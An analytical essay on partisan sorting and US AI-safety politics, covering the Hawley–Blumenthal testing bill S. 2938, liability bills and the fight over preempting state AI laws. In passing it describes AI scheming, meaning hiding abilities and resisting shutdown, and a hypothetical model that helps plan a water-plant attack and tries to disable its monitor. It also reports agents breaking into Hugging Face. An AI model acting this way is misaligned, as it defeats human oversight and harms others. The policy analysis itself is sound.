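# Partisan sorting and the bipartisan appeal of AI safety in the United States

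## What partisan sorting means and how to recognise it

AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The harms are mass casualties from weapons built with AI's help, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI systems, which advocates together call catastrophic AI risk. In American politics, "AI safety" can also mean moderating what chatbots say and removing bias from them, and people often confuse the two meanings. Concern about catastrophic risk has drawn both Republicans and Democrats since 2023. Whether it continues to depends largely on partisan sorting, the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party, whether or not those views grow more extreme.

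Most of what advocates want from government concerns the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. They want developers to test models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and some want a licensing system or a pause. The Center for AI Safety argued in a November 2026 newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, that limits on data centers would not be enough, because companies can build elsewhere and better algorithms improve models without more computing power. It said that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development process itself. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, has gone further than many. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that he wants a federal agency like those for nuclear power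 and aircraft, criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, and protection for whistleblowers.

In 2023 neither party had a settled position on AI. ChatGPT had appeared only in November 2022, and Congress had held no major vote that showed the public where the parties stood. Each party had reasons to go either way. Republicans distrusted federal regulators, but many also distrusted the large technology companies. Democrats were more willing to regulate but had friends and donors in Silicon Valley. Even at the start of the 2026 election cycle the issue was a "jump ball", meaning that neither party had control of it, according to Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist quoted in the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Flaherty thinks his party has since taken the lead, though he has an interest in saying so because he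 co-founded a group that spent $6.5 million on candidates who favored more regulation.

### Why a law on AI needs both parties

Cloture is the Senate vote that ends debate so that a bill can pass, and it normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. A presidential veto stops a bill unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, and "floor preemption" is the milder form that sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force.

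Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans in the November 2026 midterms but are still four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster (the use of unlimited debate to block a vote), as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. President Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029. Budget bills on taxes and spending can pass with 51 votes, but strict limits on their contents would make it hard to include safety rules for AI developers. Most other bills can face two filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and one on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*.

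The AI industry's largest political spending network wants one federal law to preempt state AI laws, as Gage (2026) notes in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. Forty-one senators can block that law too. If the parties sort on AI safety, neither side is likely to pass much in Congress, and state laws will probably stay in force.

### Sorting, polarization and dislike

Suppose two electorates, each with 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, vote on a proposal to require safety tests before a company releases a frontier model.

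| | Unsorted electorate | Sorted electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats in favor | 300 of 500 (60%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Republicans in favor | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All voters in favor | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Gap between the parties | 0 points | 60 points |

Total support for the tests is the same in both electorates, but a Republican senator who voted for them would face different reactions. In the unsorted electorate the vote would please most of the senator's own party, while in the sorted one it would offend 70% of the party, including many who vote in the next primary.

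Nobody has to become more extreme for the first electorate to turn into the second. 150 Democrats who dislike the tests could come to like them, while 150 Republicans who like them come to dislike them. Or people could keep their views and change parties, with 150 Republicans who like the tests becoming Democrats and 150 Democrats who dislike them becoming Republicans. Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, adds a slower route, in which older voters with mixed views die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them. The evidence he reviews suggests that people more often change their views to fit their party than their party to fit their views, although one study of abortion found the opposite.

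Polarization is the movement of views toward opposite extremes, and it can happen without sorting. Fiorina shows this with a population of 300, made up of 100 Democrats (70 liberals and 30 conservatives), 100 Republicans (70 conservatives and 30 liberals), and 100 moderate independents. If half the moderates become liberals and half become conservatives, and each group divides between the parties in the existing 70–30 proportions, the population has polarized because no moderates remain. But each party still has a minority wing of 30%, so the parties are no better sorted than before. If the moderates instead remain independents while the liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats switch parties, the parties become perfectly sorted without any polarization.

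Since the 1970s, American voters appear to have sorted more than they have polarised. In *The Partisan Sort*, Levendusky found that as politicians in Washington moved further apart, ordinary people responded mainly by rearranging themselves between the parties, and only a small minority became more extreme. Sorting can still have serious consequences for government. In *Party Sorting and Democratic Politics*, Fiorina argues that leaders of sorted parties find it harder to reach common ground and, when the parties are close in strength, have less interest in looking for it.

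Partisan sorting is also distinct from dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarization. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average score rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because feelings toward the other party got colder. The paper treats this dislike as largely distinct from disagreement over policy, and cites settings in which dislike grew while policy differences shrank.

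Sorting does seem to increase dislike between the parties. *I Disrespectfully Agree* (Mason 2015) treats party membership as a social identity, closer to supporting a sports team than to choosing an investment. People whose party and ideology don't match, such as conservative Democrats, tend to be more tolerant of the other side. When the two match, people become more loyal to their party, and more biased and angry, even if their opinions are moderate. Mason's evidence is about these broad identities, and a single issue like AI safety would presumably have a much smaller effect, but a position on it can still come to mean "one of us".

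### Five tests of an identity marker

A partisan identity marker is a position that people take, and recognise in others, as a sign of party membership. There is no agreed cut-off at which an issue becomes one. The five tests below combine signs from the research on sorting and are more a checklist than a scale.

Test 1 is a wide gap between the parties in a poll that puts the same question to representative samples of Democrats and Republicans and reports each party separately. With 500 people from each party, chance alone can produce a difference of about six points, so a gap of that size or less is weak evidence of a real difference. Abortion is an example of an issue with a wide gap. In the 2012 survey data that Fiorina uses, American voters chose among four positions on when the law should permit abortion. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans were about 40 points apart on always leaving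 it to personal choice, and weak partisans were about 20 points apart. The result also depends on how the pollster treats independents, since up to 40% of the electorate claims no party.

Test 2 requires the gap to grow over time on the same question. Checking this takes several surveys with the same wording and the same kind of sample, because a change of wording can create or hide a trend. Fiorina found that two long-running survey questions on abortion gave opposite impressions of which party had moved. Sorting can be slow. Democratic and Republican voters began to separate on abortion only after 1992, although the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. The gap can also grow without either party turning against a policy. Both parties became more accepting of same-sex marriage, but Democrats moved further. Republican support for AI rules could likewise rise while the gap widened.

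A wide and growing gap is evidence of sorting, but it could come from older differences over regulation or business that have nothing to do with party loyalty. Test 3, whether voters move when their leaders speak, addresses the cause. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders from which its voters infer what to think. The classic account of how these cues work, *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986), traces the parties' positions on racial desegregation from 1945 to 1980. Politicians diverged first, in their votes in Congress after the 1958 elections. When people were asked in 1960 which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 56% saw no difference, and the parties' public images diverged only around 1964. Voters' feelings about the parties then began to follow their views on race, and party membership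 shifted last. Carmines and Stimson hold that an issue goes through this whole sequence only if voters both see a difference between the parties and care about it, and most issues never do.

*The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* (Saunders, 2026) disputes the view that party leaders drive sorting. It restates an argument Saunders and the political scientist Alan Abramowitz have made since 1998, that voters already held consistent views and could see which party suited them once the parties made their positions clear. If leaders drive sorting, voters' views on AI safety will depend on the positions party leaders take, whereas if Saunders is right, voters will sort by their existing commitments on technology, jobs and regulation, whoever is in charge. Saunders is defending his own work, but the objection is a good one, because the order of events alone cannot settle the question.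 Polls would shift after a leader speaks whether voters were following the leader or recognising an ally.

Test 3 therefore needs stronger evidence than a pair of polls. In an experiment, researchers can tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents where a party leader stands, tell the other half nothing, and compare the answers. The next best evidence comes from interviewing the same people before and after a leader's statement. A cue from the other side may also do little harm. The LessWrong essay *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that when a cause is popular, a partisan champion gains from it and the cause loses nothing. Its examples, such as Trump's retreat on tariffs under partisan criticism, show a president yielding to pressure, but not whether his voters' opinions changed, which is what needs to be measured here.

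Test 4 is whether there is little dissent inside each party. Among voters, this measures nearly the same thing as the gap between the parties, since a party in which 90% agree has 10% dissenting. Many voters can also dissent on a deeply partisan issue. In 2012, about one in four strong Democrats wanted abortion banned or allowed only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, and about one in five strong Republicans would always have left the choice to the woman. Dissent among officials is more informative, because Fiorina's review of the research indicates that the political class sorts first and most completely. The evidence needed is officials' votes, co-sponsorship of bills and public statements, and what happens to those who break ranks. If they lose primaries or committee posts over it, the party is enforcing the position.

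Saunders sees a divide over AI within the leadership of both parties. He puts Republican senator Josh Hawley and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the critics of AI, against Vice President JD Vance and David Sacks, Trump's AI "czar". Among Democrats, he sets senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders against Representative Ritchie Torres and the investor Reid Hoffman. He warns that this divide is among politicians, donors and policy people, and may not describe voters. It also concerns attitudes to AI in general, not just to catastrophic risk.

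The fifth and last test, whether people judge others by their position, is the most demanding. Opinion polls on AI policy cannot supply the evidence, because respondents give their views on the policy and not on each other. Iyengar and colleagues review experiments that suggest how to collect it. In one, participants chose between two high school students for a college scholarship, and about 80% of Democrats and of Republicans picked the student from their own party. Even when the student from the other party had clearly better grades, the chance of picking that student never rose above 30%. To run test 5 on AI, researchers would replace the party label with a view on AI safety, then ask participants how warmly they feel toward the person and which party they think the person belongs to. Researchers need both answers because participants may dislike the opinion on its merits, or dislike people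 who talk about politics, without linking the opinion to a party. If most participants can guess the person's party from the view on AI, and treat the person accordingly, the view has become a sign of party membership.

All five tests should be run separately on the danger and on the remedy, because people can agree about one and divide by party on the other. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll of September 2026 in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents split over slowing down at the risk of falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of countries such as China. Opinions about the danger are beliefs about the technology alone, whereas opinions about slowing or regulating it also depend on what people think of Washington, business and China, where the parties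 already differ. Bipartisan worry is therefore weak evidence of bipartisan support for a law.

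## How the Hawley–Blumenthal partnership works

Politicians usually sort by party on an issue before voters do, so a senator who keeps working with the other party on one is worth watching. On AI, the best-known pair is Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Their partnership began in 2023 on the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Democrats held the Senate, so Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its ranking member, or top Republican.

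### From hearings to a licensing plan

The subcommittee opened its AI hearings on May 16, 2023, with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman among the witnesses. According to Courthouse News, Hawley asked whether AI would spread knowledge and power like the printing press or be more like the atom bomb. Blumenthal said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would cost millions of people their jobs, an argument Hawley was also making two years later.

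The witnesses on July 25 were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2023). All three have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hawley asked them about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chain security and the movement of AI jobs overseas, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Hawley's office published that account, so it reflects at least what he wanted voters to know he had asked.

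In early September 2023 the two senators published a one-page plan, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces. The plan would require companies to register with a new independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit companies and would track AI's effects on employment.

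Other parts of the plan had less to do with catastrophic risk. It would let victims sue AI companies and have Congress clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. It also called for export controls against China and Russia, labels on deepfakes and strict limits on generative AI for children. Blumenthal and Hawley are both former state attorneys general, and at the next hearing Blumenthal spoke of their "deep and abiding affection" for those officials' enforcement powers. In reply to colleagues who thought existing law was enough, he said nobody argues that rules on airlines and drugs make separate rules for cars and medical devices unnecessary. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, has the full speech, in which he hoped for a bill by the end of 2023.

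Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce their AI testing bill, S. 2938, until September 29, 2025, when Republicans controlled the Senate and Donald Trump was president again. Before then, their subcommittee continued to hold hearings, including one in September 2024 with former Google and OpenAI employees. In July 2025, the two senators also introduced a bill on the personal data and copyrighted works that companies use to train AI.

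### S. 2938 from its text

The bill is much narrower than the 2023 plan. The Energy Department would test the largest AI systems for up to seven years and advise Congress on permanent rules. The bill would not require licenses, create a new agency or give victims a right to sue. The steps below follow the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That protects companies from a regulator who keeps expanding the definition. It also means that, unless Congress acted, the threshold would stay the same even as better algorithms let companies build equally capable models with less computing power.

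Every covered developer must take part in the program. If the department asks, the developer must also provide the system's code, training data, weights (the numerical values a model learns in training, which anyone can use to run it) and details of the system's design and training.

The department's program would collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding abilities or resisting shutdown. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Testers would try at least as hard as real attackers to get past the system's safeguards, and outside assessors would take part where feasible. The definition of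 loss of control is broad enough to include any AI system that operates "beyond the scope intended" by its designers, so an agent that reorganized a folder without being asked would arguably count.

Nobody may deploy a covered system unless they take part in the program and have supplied what the department requested. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access, and includes open-source release.

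**The fine.** Breaking either rule costs at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

Within 360 days, the department must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which it must update every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification and licensing, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The department must also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape human control. The bill mentions nationalization as one option.

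If the new Congress passed the same text and it became law on March 1, 2027, the Energy Department would have until May 30 to set up the program. Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield AI, then started training a model in June using 3 × 10^26 operations. The bill would cover Larkfield immediately, because it defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start such a training run.

On September 1 the department requests the code and the weights, and Larkfield sends them. The testers get past the model's safeguards, and the model then gives useful help with an attack on a water plant. In 4 of 100 trials it also tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The department sends Larkfield a formal report on these risks, with recommendations for containing them. Larkfield disagrees with the report and releases the model unchanged on December 1.

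That release would be legal under the bill, because Larkfield took part and handed over what the department wanted, and there is no other condition. The bill doesn't give the secretary the power to block a model that does badly in the tests.

If Larkfield had refused the request, the fines would have started on September 1, while the model was still in the laboratory, and would have reached at least $91 million by December 1. The minimum fine for a full year of refusal would be $365 million, which is less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but the bill sets no maximum. A competitor that trained a similar model with 9 × 10^25 operations would owe the department nothing.

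Some accounts describe a stricter bill than this. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban on release until a system met "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* referred to "testing and approval before deployment". Reason, a libertarian magazine, also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill contains no such veto, but it doesn't define what taking part means. A secretary could take it to mean finishing every test, or could delay a release by requesting more and more material. *Review* (2025), on the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into a formal one. That prediction is reasonable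 because the bill requires a plan for licensing.

The same blog also noted that the bill provides no new money, although testers as skilled as serious attackers would be expensive. The bill's bar on release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI attributed the activity mainly to an internal research model, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright. If that model was above the threshold, S. 2938 would have let the department examine it but would not have stopped OpenAI from running it.

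### Why each senator supports it

Hawley and Blumenthal have both presented the bill as a check on reckless companies. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from his office, Hawley said Congress must not let "our national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" take second place to AI. Blumenthal said AI companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products, and listed threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. The two lists are nearly the same, and neither man mentioned human extinction.

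Hawley and Blumenthal differ in emphasis and in how they describe the problem. Blumenthal treats AI as an industry that needs safety rules, as cars and medical devices did, and he wants those rules in place before harm occurs. He often cites Congress's failure to regulate social media in time. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he dismissed a safety pledge that AI executives had just signed at the White House and that Trump had called "morally binding". He said companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

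Hawley's arguments are about power and who pays when something goes wrong. He chaired that same hearing, on "rogue" AI agents, and his witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behavior. Yet he declined to say whether AI threatened humanity's existence, because he did not know whether the warnings were accurate. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, he wanted to make companies answer for the damage, and complained of "all of this talk about the end of the world" from executives who would not accept the blame.

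This is consistent with his sponsorship of S. 2938, which would direct the Energy Department to assess whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity". A senator can vote for that assessment without having made up his mind about the answer. The tests can appeal both to people who are certain of the danger and to those who are only suspicious of the companies.

Hawley's distrust of AI companies makes him want to test their models, but it also makes him reject an antitrust exemption that some people worried about catastrophe would regard as essential. Several AI executives had warned of an existential threat and called for regulation, and Hawley accused them of also backing an exemption that would let their companies work together. "No to them writing the regulations. No to them colluding any further," he said. Someone who mainly fears a race between laboratories might welcome an agreement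 among them to slow down, which antitrust law could block, but to Hawley such an agreement looks like a cartel.

### Hawley's liability plan and his other Democratic partners

Hawley's own proposal at the hearing was liability. He had set it out the day before in the *Washington Post*, and on October 1 he and Chris Murphy, the other Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced it as the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarizes the terms. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to use reasonable safeguards. Murphy said executives could "face prison time".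 The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told the hearing that prosecutors may struggle to use hacking laws because they must prove intent, a standard written with human criminals in mind. The wording of the Hawley–Murphy bill addresses this problem, since a developer's failure to take precautions could be enough. Ohm preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful.

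Liability deters companies by making them expect to pay for harm after it happens. This is a serious limit for catastrophic risk, because no company could pay for mass casualties, and the threat of prison only partly makes up for that. But the two bills would fit together well. Under S. 2938, a developer would receive a formal federal report on what its system could do. If the report described an ability to hack, the developer could hardly claim later that it had no reason to know, though the classified parts of the testing might be hard to use in court.

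Hawley has written bills of this kind with four different Democrats.

| Bill | Democratic partner | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (July 2025) | Blumenthal | Protects personal data and copyrighted work from use in AI training |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (September 2025) | Blumenthal | Federal testing of the largest AI systems |
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Dick Durbin | Treats AI systems as products, so that people can sue over harm |
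| AI Jobs Clarity Act (fall 2025) | Mark Warner | Makes large companies and federal agencies report layoffs due to AI |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Murphy | Liability for hacking by AI agents |

The AI LEAD Act, which Josh Hawley introduced in the same week as S. 2938, shows the pattern most clearly. His office wrote that parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car injures their child, and that AI should be no different. The bill would make developers liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care, including mental anguish. Reason magazine connected the bill to two lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide after forming close relationships with chatbots.

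All five bills give ordinary people, such as parents, artists or laid-off workers, a claim on a large company or at least a right to know what it is doing. Only S. 2938 deals with loss of human control in general, though the agent bill covers one route to it. So Hawley's record is good evidence that a Republican can work with Democrats against AI companies for years, but weaker evidence that he would prioritize catastrophic risk if he had to choose.

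### How strong the partnership is

Three years of joint work have produced very little movement in the Senate. S. 2938 was referred to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on that committee, became its second cosponsor in March 2026, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered. In June, LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still showed no action since the referral and no floor debate. Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have signed on, so the bill had no support from the committee's Democrats in the form of cosponsorship.

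By contrast, when Warner and Hawley wrote to federal statistical agencies for better data on AI and jobs, nine senators signed the letter, four of them Republicans, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*. Signing a letter commits a senator to much less than cosponsoring a bill with a daily fine.

After the Hugging Face breach, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 to press for a vote. They argued that industry-led evaluations "are not enough" and that the hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and Trump was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

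The bill also faced a rival proposal, which Ted Cruz, who set the Commerce Committee's agenda as its Republican chair, was negotiating with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were considering requiring companies to take reasonable precautions. The measure would let the commerce secretary demand proof and send in auditors, and would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which gave him an institutional reason to prefer this to a program at the Energy Department. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled too by September 29.

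The Senate voted in 2025 on a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but nobody has voted on S. 2938, even in committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Without a roll call, no one can know how many senators would support it or whether Hawley's party would punish those who did.

The September 30 hearing gives some idea of the Republican side. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, and Ernst said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Ashley Moody of Florida was closer to Hawley, asking about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Among Democrats, Andy Kim of New Jersey wanted mandatory rules, and Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938.

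Conservative and libertarian opponents make three main arguments, the first of which is cost. Reason argued that S. 2938 and the AI LEAD Act would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America ahead. It did not estimate the cost, and S. 2938 would apply to very few companies. As worded, the bill would also cover a Chinese company that offered a large enough model to American users, although collecting the fine might be impossible.

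The second argument, about principle, appears in RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary that compared Hawley's liability plan to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works when a person uses AI to commit a crime, but no outside criminal directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In RedState's example, the attackers were people, a group of Chinese hackers who impersonated officials. The final bill would also hold developers liable only where they had reason to know of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards.

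The third objection is that a testing program will become something bigger. The opponents have the stronger argument here, because the bill explicitly requires the department to propose licensing and consider nationalization. The senators could only answer that Congress would still need to pass any such proposal.

Many advocates of AI safety want more than S. 2938, which would make testing compulsory but set no standard for a model to meet. On September 16, 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote to Senate leaders calling for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and no preemption of state laws beyond a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

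### A shared bill without shared reasons

Because the senators support tests for different reasons, discrediting one reason does not discredit the other. If most Republicans came to think that talk of AI catastrophe was a hoax, Hawley could go on supporting tests without changing his argument, because he never relied on claims of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach strengthened both arguments, since it was both a loss of control and a case of a company causing damage to others. The partnership has outlasted a change of president and a change of party control in the Senate.

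The partnership's weakness shows when the two senators have to choose between remedies. If courts began to hold AI companies liable under ordinary product law, that would address much of Hawley's complaint, but Blumenthal would still not have the pre-release tests he wants. There were signs of this at the September hearing, only two weeks after their joint letter, when Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938, the testing bill, while Hawley promoted a liability plan that he would soon introduce with Murphy. Hawley has not abandoned the testing bill, but it is no longer his only answer to dangerous AI and may not be the one he prefers.

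Few of Hawley's Republican colleagues have adopted his reasons. Suspicion of large technology companies is common in his party, but most of the Republicans at his own hearing gave priority to beating China, which led them to favor less regulation. For now, the partnership is better described as a durable working relationship between two senators than as a sign that their parties agree.

Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027 but will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, which will change both senators' positions again. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), but Hawley has a longer record of signing bills with Democrats, so he would be an obvious first recruit for a bill on testing or liability. Democrats might also be tempted to write a bill without Republican help. That may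 be happening in the House with the FRONTIER Act, a broad AI bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats would probably lose Hawley's support if they included antitrust relief so that the laboratories could agree to slow down.

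## What unites and divides conservative populists and progressives on AI

Hawley's complaints about AI companies are common outside the Senate too, on the right and on the left. Populists are politicians and movements that set ordinary people against powerful elites. On AI, both conservative populists and progressives, the left wing of the Democratic Party, describe a handful of very rich technology companies as that elite. The two groups' biggest shared success came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill.

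### The 99–1 vote

Ted Cruz sponsored the Senate version of the ban on enforcing state AI laws. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would have risked losing their share of $42 billion in federal broadband grants, which they were still waiting to receive under a program known as BEAD. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), the ban could have halted enforcement of Tennessee's laws on AI-generated deepfakes and on AI in schools.

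Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the proposed ban on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The ban's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. That list comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement on behalf of the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, who led the campaign against the ban, but the legal blog Inside Privacy gives the same numbers. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, also lists unions, civil rights groups and faith-based organizations among the opponents.

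The vote followed the collapse of a deal between two Republicans, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn had campaigned against the ban with Cantwell, including in an online discussion with their states' attorneys general on June 18. She then negotiated with Cruz, who agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. On June 30 Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to strike the ban entirely. Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying the new wording could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and offered the same amendment with Cantwell. Cruz blamed outside interests and urged the Senate to remove his own clause. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

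The 99 votes against the ban overstate how many senators opposed it. Once Cruz had given up, Republicans who liked the idea gained nothing by voting for it, and the Senate was in an all-night session with a July 4 deadline. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes a report in The Hill that Cruz conceded many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". A vote on the five-year version, which Cruz said Trump supported, would have been a much better test of Republican opinion, but it never took place.

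The reasons senators gave also had little to do with catastrophic risk. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents valued their states' AI laws and worried about the broadband grants. Markey talked about children, local communities and "Big Tech billionaires". Cantwell's examples of good state laws dealt with robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. A senator could have agreed with all of these arguments without believing that anyone could lose control of AI.

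The two sponsors didn't oppose preemption in principle either. Blackburn wanted states to keep their laws until Congress passed its own on children's online safety and privacy, which she expected to override the state laws. Cantwell hoped the vote would help senators work on a national framework. They agreed that Congress should not block state laws before it had something to replace them. That helped advocates of AI safety, because California and New York went on to regulate frontier developers, but it didn't commit senators to any rule for AI companies.

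### The administration tries again without Congress

The proposed ban on state laws returned within five months. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, as objecting that "states must retain the right to regulate" AI "and anything else". Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks, whom he called "a representative of Big Tech" with interests opposed to those of Trump's voters. Democratic senator Chris Murphy, who would disagree with both of them about most other things, said the AI industry controlled the White House.

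On December 11, 2025, after Congress had not passed a ban on state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws would lose BEAD broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its rules against deceptive business practices override state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.

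Trump also ordered his advisers to draft a law preempting state AI laws, with exceptions that include child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The exceptions cover the subjects that trouble conservative populists most, children and data centers, but not catastrophic risk. The order also has the Commerce Department look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Disclosure is a large part of what California and New York require of frontier developers.

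If Congress passed such a law, state rules on frontier AI could disappear, while a Republican governor who mainly wanted to protect children from chatbots would have little left to object to. The exceptions could therefore split the alliance by satisfying its conservative half. But they apply only to the draft law and would not stop the task force from suing a state over any of these subjects.

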